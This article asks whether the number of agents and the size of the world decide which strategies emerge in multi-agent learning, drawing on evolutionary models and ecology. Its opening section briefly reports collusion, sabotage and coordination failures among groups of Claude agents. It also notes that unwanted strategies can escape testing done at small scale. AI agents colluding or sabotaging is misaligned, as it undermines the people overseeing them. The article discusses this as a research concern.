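# Does the size of the population and the world decide which strategies emerge in multi-agent learning?

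## What it means for size to decide which strategies appear

Multi-agent learning is a branch of machine learning in which many artificial agents learn or evolve in a shared world. The agents often behave in ways that nobody programmed, and some of those behaviours seem to depend on the size of the world. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated creatures that need water to live and can find rich food far inland. Creatures with a compass came to fetch that food in every run at the three larger world sizes, but in only some runs at the two smallest.

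The question matters in practice because people often train agents in small groups and then run them in larger ones. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four language-model agents and tested them in teams of up to sixteen. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) trained at most 140 agents at a time to move across a map without colliding, and ran some of its tests with 16,000 to 20,000. If an unwanted strategy can appear only in groups larger than those used in training, testing at the training size will not reveal it.

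*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers still build and test AI systems in isolation, although groups of these systems could develop capabilities or goals that no single member has. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of its Claude agents, and warns that individually harmless quirks might combine to produce unwanted results. Developers outside large laboratories can run into such problems too, because training a group of agents can be inexpensive. The worked example in Hugging Face's training guide, *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), costs about $50 to run.

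### Agents, policies and strategies

An agent is a program that repeatedly senses its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule that turns what it senses into actions, usually a neural network. Adjusting the network's weights, the numbers inside it, changes what the agent does.

Two processes commonly make those adjustments. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a reward changes the policy. In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) built a world modelled on online role-playing games and gave each agent one point for every time step it stayed alive. Training then shifted the weights towards actions that had led to longer lives. The second is evolution, which needs no points. In the inland-foraging simulation, an agent that has gathered enough resources produces a copy of itself with small random changes to the weights. Policies that are good at feeding and breeding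 become common because the agents that carry them leave more copies.

An emergent strategy is a pattern of behaviour that either process produces without the designer specifying it. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek. They rewarded a team of hiders for staying out of sight and a team of seekers for spotting them, and gave no reward for touching the boxes and ramps in the arena. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers later learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps away at the edge of the arena. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games the seekers were climbing onto boxes and riding them to the shelter.

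A niche is a way of surviving in an environment, defined by which resources an agent uses and where or when it uses them. When Suarez and colleagues trained eight separate populations on one map, the populations moved into different regions and so avoided competing for the same food.

### What "scale" can refer to

A claim that some strategy needs scale could be about any of seven quantities. Population size is the number of agents alive and interacting in one world at one time. World size is the extent of the space they share, and density is the number of agents per unit of that space. Resources set the carrying capacity, which is the population a world can sustain. The other three quantities are the length of the run, the number of distinct policies and the number of parallel copies of the world.

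The example world is a grid of 100 by 100 cells with 100 agents, and food grows back fast enough to feed all of them. The agents share one policy, and the run lasts a million steps in a single copy of the world. In the table, one quantity doubles at a time, and the total food supply stays the same unless stated otherwise.

| What doubles | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Population size: 200 agents | Twice the crowding, half the food per agent | Distances across the grid |
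| World size: 20,000 cells | Half the crowding, food farther apart, longer journeys possible | Food per agent |
| Density: the same 100 agents on 5,000 cells | More encounters, shorter journeys | Population size, food per agent |
| Resources: food for 200 | Less competition, or more agents if they can breed | Space |
| Length of the run: two million steps | Twice as long for a lucky discovery, and for extinction | The rules and the space |
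| Distinct policies: two, with 50 agents each | Room for two ways of life, half the experience per policy | Number of agents, food |
| Parallel copies: two separate worlds | Twice the experience for training | The number of neighbours any agent can meet |

Density is population size divided by world size, so changing one of the three always changes at least one of the others. The usual remedy is to increase the number of agents and the size of the grid together. The scaling experiment in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for populations from 2 to 128 agents. Four agents get a 14 by 14 grid and 128 agents get an 80 by 80 grid, which keeps about one agent for every 50 cells. But larger grids take longer to cross, and the time allowed per episode rises from 28 steps on the smaller of these grids to 160 on the larger, so even this careful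 design changes episode length along with size.

The effect of resources is easy to overlook. *Theory of Scene* (2026) increases the number of agents sharing a pasture from 5 to 100 while keeping the pasture's capacity at 100. All the standard methods have nearly collapsed by 50 agents, but each agent's fair share has also shrunk to a tenth of what it was, so either crowding or scarcity could explain the collapse. Where agents can breed and die, the food supply may also determine the population size, whatever number the experimenter starts with. Bejjani and colleagues started worlds of the same size with between 128 and 8,192 agents, and the populations soon converged.

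Experiments that compare population sizes can match run length by interactions per agent or by total interactions. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) matches it per agent. Its populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents learn to agree on names for things, with an average of 100,000 interactions per agent, so the total rises from 500,000 interactions in the smallest population to 50 million in the largest. With equal totals, each member of the largest population would have had a hundredth as much practice as each member of the smallest. Either choice is defensible, and they could easily give different answers about the effect of population size.

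A large population of agents can have few policies. Agents commonly all share one network, and *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) points out that this restricts how individual their behaviour can be. The sixteen agents in the largest team of Jha and colleagues are copies of one model, whereas each of the more than 60,000 agents in the largest inland-foraging worlds has its own evolved network. When Suarez and colleagues varied the numbers of agents and policies separately, more agents led to wider exploration of the map, and more policies led to a sharper division into niches. Variety can even fall as agents are added. In one system that *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) examines, a measure of diversity fell from 43.2% to 33.3% when the number of agents rose from 100 to 500.

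Running parallel copies of a world gives agents more experience to learn from without adding agents to any one world. Suarez and colleagues ran each experiment in 100 worlds at once, and agents could not meet those in other worlds. In the hide-and-seek work, training succeeded when each update to the policy drew on 32,000 or more short stretches of play, and never converged with 16,000 or 8,000. The teams had one to three members throughout, so reporting only that "scale was critical" would mislead readers about the number of agents.

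### Four ways for size to matter

A *hard limit* is a size below which a strategy cannot arise or cannot be useful, no matter how long the run lasts. For example, three people cannot play bridge because it needs four players. The size of the world can also set a hard limit. A world 64 cells wide has no food 200 cells from the shore, so a policy for fetching food from that distance would be useless there.

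A *persistence threshold* is a size below which a strategy may arise but is soon lost, often because the population dies out. For example, a traveller can start a measles epidemic in a small town, but it soon runs out of people who can still catch the disease. *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles* traces local disappearances of the disease to the deep troughs between major epidemics. According to the review *Urban Scaling of Health Outcomes*, the statistician M. S. Bartlett put the persistence threshold for measles in cities at 300,000 to 400,000 people.

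Epidemiologists distinguish this from the conditions a disease needs to spread at all. Peel, Pulliam and colleagues (2014), in *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence*, call those conditions an invasion threshold, which depends on the density or proportion of people who can catch the disease. Even above this threshold, a disease can die out by chance, as one introduction in four does when each early case would infect four others on average. A useful new strategy can vanish in the same way if its first carrier dies before leaving a copy.

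Peel and colleagues also warn that the critical size for persistence is ill-defined because it depends on what counts as persisting. They defined persistence as even odds of lasting ten years. By that definition, the critical size in their model of wild mammals varied more than a hundredfold depending only on how tightly births clustered in the year. A persistence threshold for a strategy likewise means little without stated odds and a length of time.

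A *rate effect* changes how quickly or how often agents find a strategy, but no size makes finding it impossible. Ten people searching a field for lost keys will usually find them sooner than one person, but one person will find them eventually. A deadline can make a rate effect look like a hard limit. In hide-and-seek, teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a lone hider before the seekers could move, and Baker and colleagues conclude that larger teams can achieve what a smaller team could not. With more time, the lone hider might well have locked all the boxes.

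The fourth possibility is that the same stable outcomes exist at every size, but *size changes which one a group settles on*. People walking towards each other in a corridor can keep left or keep right, and either custom works once everyone follows it. Among a few people, the side that the first person happens to step to may become the custom. In a large crowd, such accidents cancel out, and a slight shared preference for one side can decide the custom every time.

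Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied language-model agents that had to agree on one of two words. Above a certain group size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the words. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that the other word would also have been stable in some cases, but large groups starting from the same conditions never reached it.

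If a strategy appears in large worlds but is missing at the end of runs in small ones, any of the four possibilities could explain it. Putting agents that already have the strategy into a small world helps to separate them. If these agents do no better than their neighbours, a hard limit is likely. If they prosper for a while and then disappear, the cause is probably a persistence threshold. If the strategy takes over and stays, it was already workable in small worlds, and agents there had either been slow to find it or had settled on something else.

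### What small runs can predict

The distinction determines how much researchers can learn about a large experiment from a small one. If a strategy appears in one of every twenty small runs, a researcher can measure that rate at several sizes, fit a curve and estimate, though perhaps poorly, how soon the strategy will appear in a world a hundred times larger.

Below a hard size limit, the strategy never appears in any run. The count is zero whether the limit is just above the tested size, far above it, or absent because the strategy does not exist. Hammond and colleagues describe a related danger, the phase transition, in which a small change, such as the arrival of new agents, abruptly changes the behaviour of a whole system.

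A strategy can be absent from every small run even when no hard limit rules it out. If it has a 3% chance of appearing in each small run, it will appear in none of a hundred runs about 5% of the time. A single world that offered as many chances as those hundred runs combined would produce it about 95% of the time.

A strategy that persists only above a certain size can still appear briefly in smaller runs, but recording only the final state will miss it. When size affects which of two stable outcomes a group reaches, small runs also give some evidence of the effect, because small groups reach both outcomes in proportions that shift with size. This evidence can mislead. For one pair of words, Flint and colleagues found that agents built on the model Llama preferred one word when alone, and that the preference flipped only in groups of six or more. Extrapolating from groups of up to five would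 have given the wrong word for larger groups.

### The independent-trials baseline

A large world can produce a strategy more often than a small one simply because it has more chances to do so. If walls divided the large world into many small ones, each would have its own chance of producing the strategy, and the more of them there were, the likelier it would be that at least one did. That probability is the independent-trials baseline. To show that population size or space matters in itself, a study has to find that the strategy appears more often in the undivided world than this baseline predicts.

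Jha and colleagues apply this standard to their own method. They write that a trained group is worth having only if it does better than the same number of agents working alone, since a group can look better simply by making more attempts. They therefore gave the solitary agents the same training budget and the same allowance of text per agent, and counted them as successful if any one of them solved the problem. When the task was to search a maze of rooms, the communicating group still did better by up to 9.4 percentage points, a margin that extra attempts cannot explain, and its members repeated nearly 50% less of each other's work.

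The inland foragers look less impressive by the same measure. The largest world, 1,024 cells on a side, covers as much ground as 256 of the smallest, and two of the four smallest runs produced inland foraging. If that is anywhere near the true rate, 256 separate small worlds would almost certainly produce it many times. The baseline alone would therefore be enough to explain why every run in the largest world produced it.

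## What mathematical models predict about numbers and space

Biologists have long used mathematical models to study how population size affects which inherited traits spread. Many of these models also apply to simulated agents that copy themselves with small random changes. The simplest case is an innovation that needs only one change and helps its carrier immediately, such as a slightly better way of finding food.

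### How soon a useful innovation appears

Suppose a world holds N agents, and in each generation N newborns replace their parents. Each newborn has a small probability μ of carrying the innovation, so about Nμ new carriers appear per generation. Carriers leave 1 + s offspring on average, where s is the innovation's advantage, and other agents leave one.

Most new carriers' lines die out by chance despite their advantage. Let v be the chance that a single carrier's line lasts. The line dies out only if the lines of all the carrier's offspring die out. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for independent chance events) with mean 1 + s, where s is the advantage, then 1 − v = e^(−(1 + s)v). For small s, v is close to 2s, so an innovation with a 5% advantage survives about one time in ten.

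Multiplying the two numbers gives a rate of about 2sNμ successful innovations per generation. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) uses the same rate. In some models the factor is s instead of 2s because the number of offspring varies more from agent to agent, but the rate is still proportional to N.

For example, if s = 0.05, μ = 0.000001 and a run lasts 2,000 generations, a population of 500 agents has an expected 0.00005 successes per generation, or 0.1 per run. The chance of at least one success in the run is then 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. With 32,000 agents, the expected number per run is 6.4 and the chance is about 99.8%.

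| Agents | Average wait for a success | Chance of success in one run | Chance that ten runs all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 generations | 2% | 82% |
| 500 | 20,000 generations | 10% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 5,000 generations | 33% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 1,250 generations | 80% | Practically zero |
| 32,000 | 310 generations | 99.8% | Practically zero |

The rate at which the strategy emerges rises linearly with the number of agents. Yet a researcher who made ten runs with 100 agents and ten with 32,000 would most likely see the strategy emerge in none of the small worlds and all of the large ones. The researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the strategy needs thousands of agents.

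Longer runs would reveal the mistake. Only the product of agents and generations matters here, so 100 agents over 640,000 generations do as well as 32,000 agents over 2,000. If the population size at which a strategy starts to appear falls fourfold when the runs are four times as long, the cause is probably a rate effect. The time a surviving line needs to spread makes little difference. At 5% per generation, growing from ten carriers to half of 32,000 agents takes about 160 generations.

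The same arithmetic gives the independent-trials baseline. If one world produces the strategy with probability p, then k independent worlds produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For 64 worlds of 500 agents each, this comes to 99.8%, the same as for one world of 32,000. In this model, a large world is no more likely to produce the strategy than many small ones with the same total population. The only difference is how far the strategy spreads afterwards, since it would reach everyone in the large world but only about six of the 64 small worlds would have it.

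### Weak advantages and chance

The survival probability of 2s assumes a large population. In a small population, a strategy can spread to every agent by chance, whether or not it is useful. The fixation probability is the chance that a strategy starting in one agent spreads to all N.

Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, use a standard model called the Moran process. At each step, one agent reproduces, with fitter agents more likely to do so, and its copy replaces a random agent. For a constant advantage s, the fixation probability is

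(1 − 1/(1 + s)) / (1 − 1/(1 + s)^N).

If the strategy makes no difference (s = 0), the probability is 1/N, because one of the N agents will eventually be the ancestor of everyone and each has the same chance. An advantage matters only as far as it raises the probability above 1/N.

In a population of ten, a 1% advantage raises the fixation probability from 10% to 10.5%, and a 1% disadvantage lowers it only to 9.6%. In a population of 1,000, the neutral fixation probability is 0.1%. The same advantage raises it to 1%, and the same disadvantage lowers it to about one in 2.3 million.

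In a population of size N, an advantage must exceed about 1/N to outweigh luck. When one lineage takes over by luck alone, this typically takes on the order of N generations. Over that time, an advantage of s per generation adds up to about sN. If sN is well below one, luck decides the outcome before the advantage has much effect.

For such weak advantages, population size has almost no effect on how often a new strategy takes over. A larger population produces more new carriers, Nμ per generation, but each has only a 1/N chance of spreading its strategy to the whole population, so the rate of takeover is μ at any size. Harmful strategies take over less often as the population grows. An unwanted behaviour that slightly handicaps its carriers could therefore become universal in a small test population but never in a large one.

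### When cooperation can start

The value of many strategies depends on how many other agents use them. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

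A player using the strategy "tit for tat" cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Over ten rounds, two such players earn 30 points each, and two players who always defect earn 10 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a player who always defects, the first earns 9 and the second earns 14.

A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors scores 9 points per partner, while the defectors score 10. Tit-for-tat outscores defection only when more than one in 17 players uses it. In a mean-field model, where each agent responds to the average of an infinite population, a single newcomer can never reach that threshold. In a finite population, a few lucky births can push the strategy past it. Researchers also use the mean-field simplification to model conventions among language-model agents.

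Nowak and colleagues say selection favours a newcomer if its fixation probability is above 1/N. They proved that selection favours a single reciprocator if the barrier is below one third, provided the population is large and payoffs only weakly affect reproduction (the *one-third rule*). The barrier in this example is 1/17, so tit for tat easily meets the one-third condition.

*The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) explains where the third comes from. Most invasions fail early, while the newcomers are still rare. If we count only the steps that change the number of newcomers, the time a population spends with a share x of newcomers is proportional to 1 − x. The average share over an invasion attempt is therefore one third, so a player meets residents twice as often as newcomers. Newcomers that do better than residents against this mixture succeed more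 often than they would by chance.

Population size also matters. Under weak selection, tit for tat needs at least four players if each pair plays ten rounds, and at least ten players if each pair plays four. With three rounds, the barrier is exactly one third and no population is large enough. In a very small group, helping a partner means helping a large share of one's competitors. In a very large one, many players must adopt the strategy by luck before it has an advantage, about 100 in a population of 1,700. Nowak and colleagues conclude that intermediate sizes are best for starting cooperation.

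Below the minimum size, cooperation can still take over by chance, but less often than a neutral strategy would. Population size can also change which of two strategies selection protects from replacement. In one of their examples, with the same payoffs throughout, selection protects only strategy B in populations of up to 12, both strategies from 13 to 52, and only strategy A from 53 upwards.

These results depend on selection being weak relative to the size of the population. Sample and Allen show that the one-third rule disappears if the population becomes very large while the strength of selection stays fixed. Selection then cannot favour a newcomer that does worse than the residents when rare. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* (2018) suggests that a similar rule may not hold when the population size fluctuates, as it does in worlds where agents breed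 and die. Experimenters can also hide the difficulty by accident if they introduce tit for tat in a tenth of the population at once, because it then starts above the barrier.

### Strategies that need two steps

Some strategies require two changes, and the first is harmful without the second. For example, storing food wastes effort until an agent can also find its stores again. Biologists call getting past this harmful stage "crossing a fitness valley".

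Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, describe two ways a population can acquire a beneficial pair of changes when the first change alone is harmful. In a small population, the first change can spread to every agent by chance, and the second can then appear in any of them. In a large population, the first change almost never spreads to every agent, but small groups of carriers keep appearing and dying out. Occasionally a carrier makes the second change before its group dies out, and its descendants spread. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak named this route *stochastic tunnelling* in 2004. Haeno, Maruvka and colleagues (2013), in *Stochastic Tunneling of Two Mutations in a Population of Cancer Cells*, study it as a way for cells to acquire two mutations on the path to cancer.

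The chance of tunnelling depends on how long a group of carriers lasts. If the first change reduces an agent's offspring by a fraction δ, a group rarely grows beyond about 1/δ members or lasts much longer than 1/δ generations, and it reaches that size with a probability of only about δ. A group that does has about 1/δ² chances to make the second change, each succeeding with probability μs. Multiplying these three numbers gives each carrier of the first change a chance of about μs/δ of founding a line that crosses the valley.

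The waiting times below come from the formulas of Weissman and colleagues, with μ set to one in a million for both steps, a 0.2% disadvantage for the first step alone and a 5% advantage for the finished strategy. The times combine the two routes and assume that no agent reverses the first step.

| Agents | Average wait | Main route |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 million generations | First step takes over by luck |
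| 500 | 1.7 million generations | First step takes over by luck |
| 2,000 | 8 million generations | Both |
| 8,000 | 5 million generations | Tunnelling |
| 32,000 | 1.3 million generations | Tunnelling |

A population of 100 crosses this valley as quickly as one of 32,000, and a population of 2,000 takes about six times as long as either. The middle-sized population is large enough for selection to remove the harmful first step but too small to produce many groups of carriers. Testing only 100 and 2,000 agents would suggest that larger populations find the strategy more slowly, while testing only 2,000 and 32,000 would suggest the opposite.

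Ochs and Desai found a similar pattern when a simpler improvement competes with the two-step strategy. Their model assumes that an agent cannot usefully combine the two, so whichever takes over first prevents the other from spreading. Populations of intermediate size were most likely to settle for the simpler improvement, even when it led to no further improvement.

Mixing parents' traits can make large populations much worse at crossing fitness valleys. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations*, found that a little mixing speeds up crossing, but when mixing is frequent and the first change substantially reduces fitness, the wait grows exponentially with population size. Breeding with ordinary agents keeps separating the two changes, so a large population effectively never acquires the strategy. Evolutionary algorithms that combine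 the weights of two parent networks might have the same problem.

### How long a strategy lasts

A population can die out by chance even if its members have more than enough food to replace themselves. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) reviews the mathematics of how long this takes. If the only randomness is in births and deaths, the expected time to extinction grows exponentially with the carrying capacity K.

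In one model, births become rarer as the world fills up, until they balance deaths at K members. Bad luck can take the population a little below K, but births then outnumber deaths because there is less crowding, so the population tends to recover. To go extinct, it has to fall to zero one step at a time against that tendency. The probability of this is roughly the product of the ratios of deaths to births at each step. Every ratio below K is less than one, and a larger K adds more of them, so the probability of extinction shrinks exponentially as K grows.

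If each member would leave two offspring in an uncrowded world, the expected time to extinction is about 2√(π/K) × e^(0.386K) average lifetimes, where K is the carrying capacity. That is about 1,800 lifetimes for a capacity of 20 and about 120 million for a capacity of 50. In a run lasting 10,000 lifetimes, the smaller population would almost certainly die out, and the larger one would have about a one in 12,000 chance of dying out.

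The same argument applies to the users of a single strategy within a larger population. A world of 1,000 agents might have enough inland food for only 20 specialists, who would be at risk even though the population as a whole was safe. A world three times as large would have room for 60, which would protect them. They would also establish themselves fairly quickly. *On the Establishment, Persistence, and Inevitable Extinction of Populations* (Hamza and Jagers, 2014) shows that a population that survives its first few generations fills its habitat in a time proportional to the logarithm of K.

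Large numbers give much less protection against events that affect everyone at once, such as droughts. Ovaskainen and Meerson report that when strong, brief shocks of this kind dominate, the expected time to extinction grows only as a power of the carrying capacity, K. If the exponent is one, doubling K only doubles the expected time. If bad conditions last long enough, the expected time hardly depends on K.

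Some populations also shrink when they become too sparse, for example because their members cannot find mates. Biologists call this an Allee effect. A strategy that depends on finding partners, such as hunting in groups, could have the same problem. Unless it gets lucky, such a population dies out if it starts below a critical number. If the world cannot support that many members, the strategy cannot last there, however many members it starts with.

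### How much room a population needs

Space can limit a population even when its numbers are large. *Extinction dynamics of a discrete population in an oasis* (2015) revisits a model by Kierstead, Skellam and Slobodkin in which a population lives on a strip of good habitat. Members reproduce at rate r and wander at random, with D measuring how fast they spread. Any that leave the strip die.

On a strip of length L, the population density settles into the shape sin(πx/L), which is highest in the middle and zero at both edges. Agents wander off the edges at a rate of Dπ²/L², so the population grows at a rate of r − Dπ²/L². It therefore grows only if L is greater than π√(D/r), the critical patch length. For agents that move one cell in a random direction each time step, D is 0.5. If they also multiply at 1% per time step, they need a strip at least about 22 cells long.

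A strip of 30 cells can therefore support these agents, but two strips of 15 cannot, although the total habitat is the same. *Population growth and persistence in a heterogeneous environment* (2008) explains that two patches have four ends, which doubles the rate of loss. Adding more 15-cell strips does not help, because p in the formula for independent worlds is zero in the long run for a strip of that length, so the total remains zero for any k. A strategy that persisted in the 30-cell strip would beat the independent-trials baseline.

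The minimum patch length depends on the habitat. *Crossing-effect in non-isolated and non-symmetric systems of patches* (2017) notes that a smaller patch is enough if agents can survive outside it for a while. *Critical patch size reduction by heterogeneous diffusion* (2020) finds that, for the same average speed, the minimum length is typically shorter if agents spread faster in some parts of the patch than in others.

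The critical length applies to a patch of habitat, not necessarily to the whole simulated world. If a grid has walls at its edges, no agents are lost there. But an oasis within the grid loses agents to the surrounding desert, and a small grid may not have room for an oasis that reaches the critical length.

### Rock-paper-scissors on a grid

Space can also determine how many strategies survive together. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, simulated three strategies on a square grid. Rock kills scissors, scissors kills paper and paper kills rock, a cycle similar to one among three strains of bacteria in laboratory experiments. Each killing leaves an empty cell, which a neighbour can fill by reproducing. Agents also swap places with their neighbours or move into empty cells at a rate ε.

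The researchers define mobility, M, as 2ε divided by the number of cells, which is proportional to the share of the world an agent explores in one generation. They started with all three strategies mixed at random, on grids from 20 by 20 to 200 by 200, and checked how often only one remained after a time proportional to the number of cells. With equal rates of killing and reproduction, the outcome changed at a mobility of about 0.00045. Below that value, extinction became rarer as the grid grew, and all three strategies coexisted. Above it, two disappeared.

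At low mobility, the strategies form rotating spirals on the grid in which each strategy replaces the one it beats, but none can do so everywhere at once. The distance between successive waves of a spiral depends on how far agents move, so it stays the same number of cells on a larger grid. The strategies stop coexisting once that distance exceeds about 80% of the grid's width.

Enlarging the world can therefore bring mobility below the threshold without changing the agents. In one simulation, ε was 6 on a 200 by 200 grid, giving a mobility of 0.0003. All three strategies survived, and the waves were about 130 cells apart. On a 100 by 100 grid, the same agents would have a mobility of 0.0012, and two of the strategies would die out. For all three to survive, the grid must be at least roughly 160 cells wide.

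The larger grid also holds more agents, but the strategies survive because of the extra space. Above the critical mobility, adding cells and agents made extinction more certain when each agent still roamed the same share of the world. Four separate 100 by 100 grids would not preserve the strategies as one 200 by 200 grid does, because the spirals would not fit in any of the smaller grids.

In a different version of the game, a large enough population can keep the strategies near an even mix without any spatial structure. *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations* (Claussen and Traulsen, 2008) studies agents that can meet any other agent, so distance plays no part. If a loss lowers an agent's payoff by less than a win raises it, selection pushes the population back towards an even mix when chance moves it away. Under one rule for copying successful agents, selection is stronger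 than chance in populations larger than 21/(w(1 − c)), where w is the strength of selection and c is the size of the loss relative to the gain from a win. With w = 1 and c = 0.8, the threshold is 105 agents. If a loss lowers the payoff by more than a win raises it, the even mix is unstable in a population of any size.

### Which of these effects apply to learning agents

The models fall into the three categories as follows.

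| Model | What happens in a small world | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|
| One useful change | The wait is longer | Rate effect |
| Very weak advantage | Luck outweighs the advantage | Rate effect |
| Reciprocal cooperation | Selection opposes it below a minimum number | Rate effect, though size can also change which strategy prevails |
| Two changes, the first harmful | The wait may be longer or shorter | Rate effect |
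| Extinction by bad luck | Users of the strategy die out sooner | Persistence threshold |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Two of the three strategies disappear | Persistence threshold |
| Strategy that needs partners | There may be no room for the critical number | Hard limit |
| Patch of habitat | Losses at the edges exceed births | Hard limit |

Most of these results assume that each agent keeps its strategy for life and passes it on to its offspring. This assumption fits the inland foragers of Bejjani and colleagues, although their numbers fluctuate and many of the formulas assume a constant population. It does not fit agents that learn within a lifetime, because they can try many behaviours before they die, so the number of births no longer measures the number of attempts. Their behaviour also changes in response to rewards, not purely at random, so the chance of finding a strategy may rise steadily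 as training continues.

If 1,000 agents share one policy network, each update changes all of them at once, and no strategy has to spread from one agent to the next. The N in 2sNμ and 1/N counts competing variants, so N is 1 here, not 1,000. Additional agents still provide more experience to learn from, but these formulas do not describe how much that helps.

Tunnelling also fails with a single policy, because no small group can take a harmful first step while everyone else continues as before. Strategies are also lost in a different way, because an agent's death removes nothing from the shared network but later training can overwrite what the network has learned. A single network can learn to play rock, paper and scissors in turn, or it can forget one while practising another. This is one reason developers often keep several policies when they train agents for competitive games.

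Learners that copy one another are closer to the biological models. Ohtsuki and colleagues note that the one-third rule also holds when agents compare payoffs in pairs and the less successful agent imitates the other. A population of separate policies that copy their better-performing neighbours could therefore show many of the same effects of population size, with N equal to the number of policies.

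Limits set by the layout of the world depend less on how agents learn. The critical patch length is calculated for agents that wander randomly, so agents that learn to turn back at the edge could survive in a smaller patch. But agents cannot learn to fetch distant food in a world too small to contain any.

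## What islands, lakes and human societies show

Islands and lakes are natural worlds of many sizes, where life has evolved for thousands or millions of years. Biologists can compare them to see which ways of life exist in the small ones and which exist only in the large ones. But they cannot change an island's size while keeping everything else the same, as the designer of a simulation can.

### Why larger places hold more species

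The number of species S in a place usually grows with its area A, roughly as

S = cA^z,

where c is the number of species expected in one unit of area and z determines how fast the number rises. Jardim de Queiroz, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Recent and Rapid Assembly of an Island Species–Area Relationship*, fitted this formula to the native fish of 79 lakes around the Alps. They found a z of 0.25 and a c of about 8 species per square kilometre. The formula therefore predicts about 8 species in a lake of 1 km² and 16 in a lake of 16 km². It is only an approximation, and a curve that levels off at about 34 species fitted these lakes better.

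Larger places could hold more species simply because they hold more individuals. A pond with 50 fish drawn at random from a region with hundreds of species can contain at most 50 of those species. This explanation is the ecological counterpart of the independent-trials baseline.

Larger places also tend to contain more kinds of habitat. A species that lives on cave walls cannot live on an island without caves. Finally, there is a persistence threshold, because larger populations are less likely to die out by chance, so larger places lose fewer species.

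The Bahamas are a clear case of such losses. About 10,000 years ago, the Great Bahamas Bank was a single island that rivalled Cuba in size. Rising seas then broke it into thousands of islands, which today have between one and four species each of *Anolis*, small lizards called anoles, with more species on the larger islands. *Ecological and evolutionary determinants of the species-area relation in Caribbean anoline lizards* (Losos, 1996) concludes that the smaller fragments lost more of their original species.

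### Equal samples from unequal fragments

Taking equal samples from a small forest and a large one is a fairer test of whether size itself matters than counting every species in each, because the large forest would have more species even if it were just many patches like the small one. Suppose a researcher sets ten beetle traps for a week in a 1-hectare fragment of forest and ten more in a 100-hectare fragment. If the small fragment is just a random piece of the original forest, both sets of traps should catch about the same number of beetles and of species. If the traps in the small fragment catch fewer, something about living there must be worse.

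*Location‐scale models and cross validation to advance quantitative evidence synthesis* describes how, in 2020, Chase and colleagues applied this test to 123 studies covering 1,509 habitat fragments. Samples from small fragments contained fewer individuals and species than random sampling predicts, and a few common species made up more of the total. Possible reasons include harsh conditions near the edges, fewer animals arriving from elsewhere, and chance extinctions in small populations. The shortfall was smaller in some places where people had cleared the surrounding habitat more than a century earlier, because new species had moved in.

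This is good evidence that size affects what happens inside a fragment. But each comparison was between single fragments, whereas the independent-trials baseline combines many small worlds. Ten small fragments might each keep a different set of species and together have as many species as one large fragment.

### Longer food chains in larger lakes

The length of a food chain is a better sign of new ways of life than the number of species, since ten species of beetle may all live in much the same way. An extra link in the chain means that some animal now lives by eating predators that nothing ate before.

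Post, Pace and Hairston (2000), in *Ecosystem size determines food-chain length in lakes*, measured the length of food chains in 25 lakes in northeastern North America, with volumes from 380,000 to 1.7 trillion cubic metres. Ecologists had disagreed about whether food-chain length depends on the size of an ecosystem or on how much food its plants and algae produce. The two had varied together in earlier surveys, so Post and colleagues chose lakes in which they did not. They used phosphorus as a measure of productivity because it limits algal growth in these lakes.

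To find out how high in the food chain each fish fed, they used a heavy form of nitrogen that builds up by about 3.4 parts per thousand with each link. Algae are at level 1, and the mussels and snails that eat them are at level 2. The level of a fish is therefore

2 + (fish nitrogen − mussel and snail nitrogen) / 3.4.

A fish 8.5 parts per thousand above the mussels and snails is at level 4.5. The level can be a fraction because most fish eat prey from more than one level.

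The top predator's level in the food chain rose from about 3.5 in the smallest lakes to about 5 in the Great Lakes. Lake volume explained 80% of the variation, and productivity had no detectable effect. The level rose by 0.2 for every tenfold increase in volume, so one full extra level required a lake about 100,000 times larger.

Part of the increase came from new predators, such as lake trout, which were missing from the smallest lakes. The rest came from changes lower in the food chain. Larger lakes had additional small predators, such as a freshwater shrimp, and probably gave prey more places to hide, which would let predators specialise instead of eating whatever they could find. As a result, the same species fed at a higher level in a larger lake. Measurements from small lakes might have been enough to predict this gradual trend, but not that lake trout would be the top predator in some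 larger lakes.

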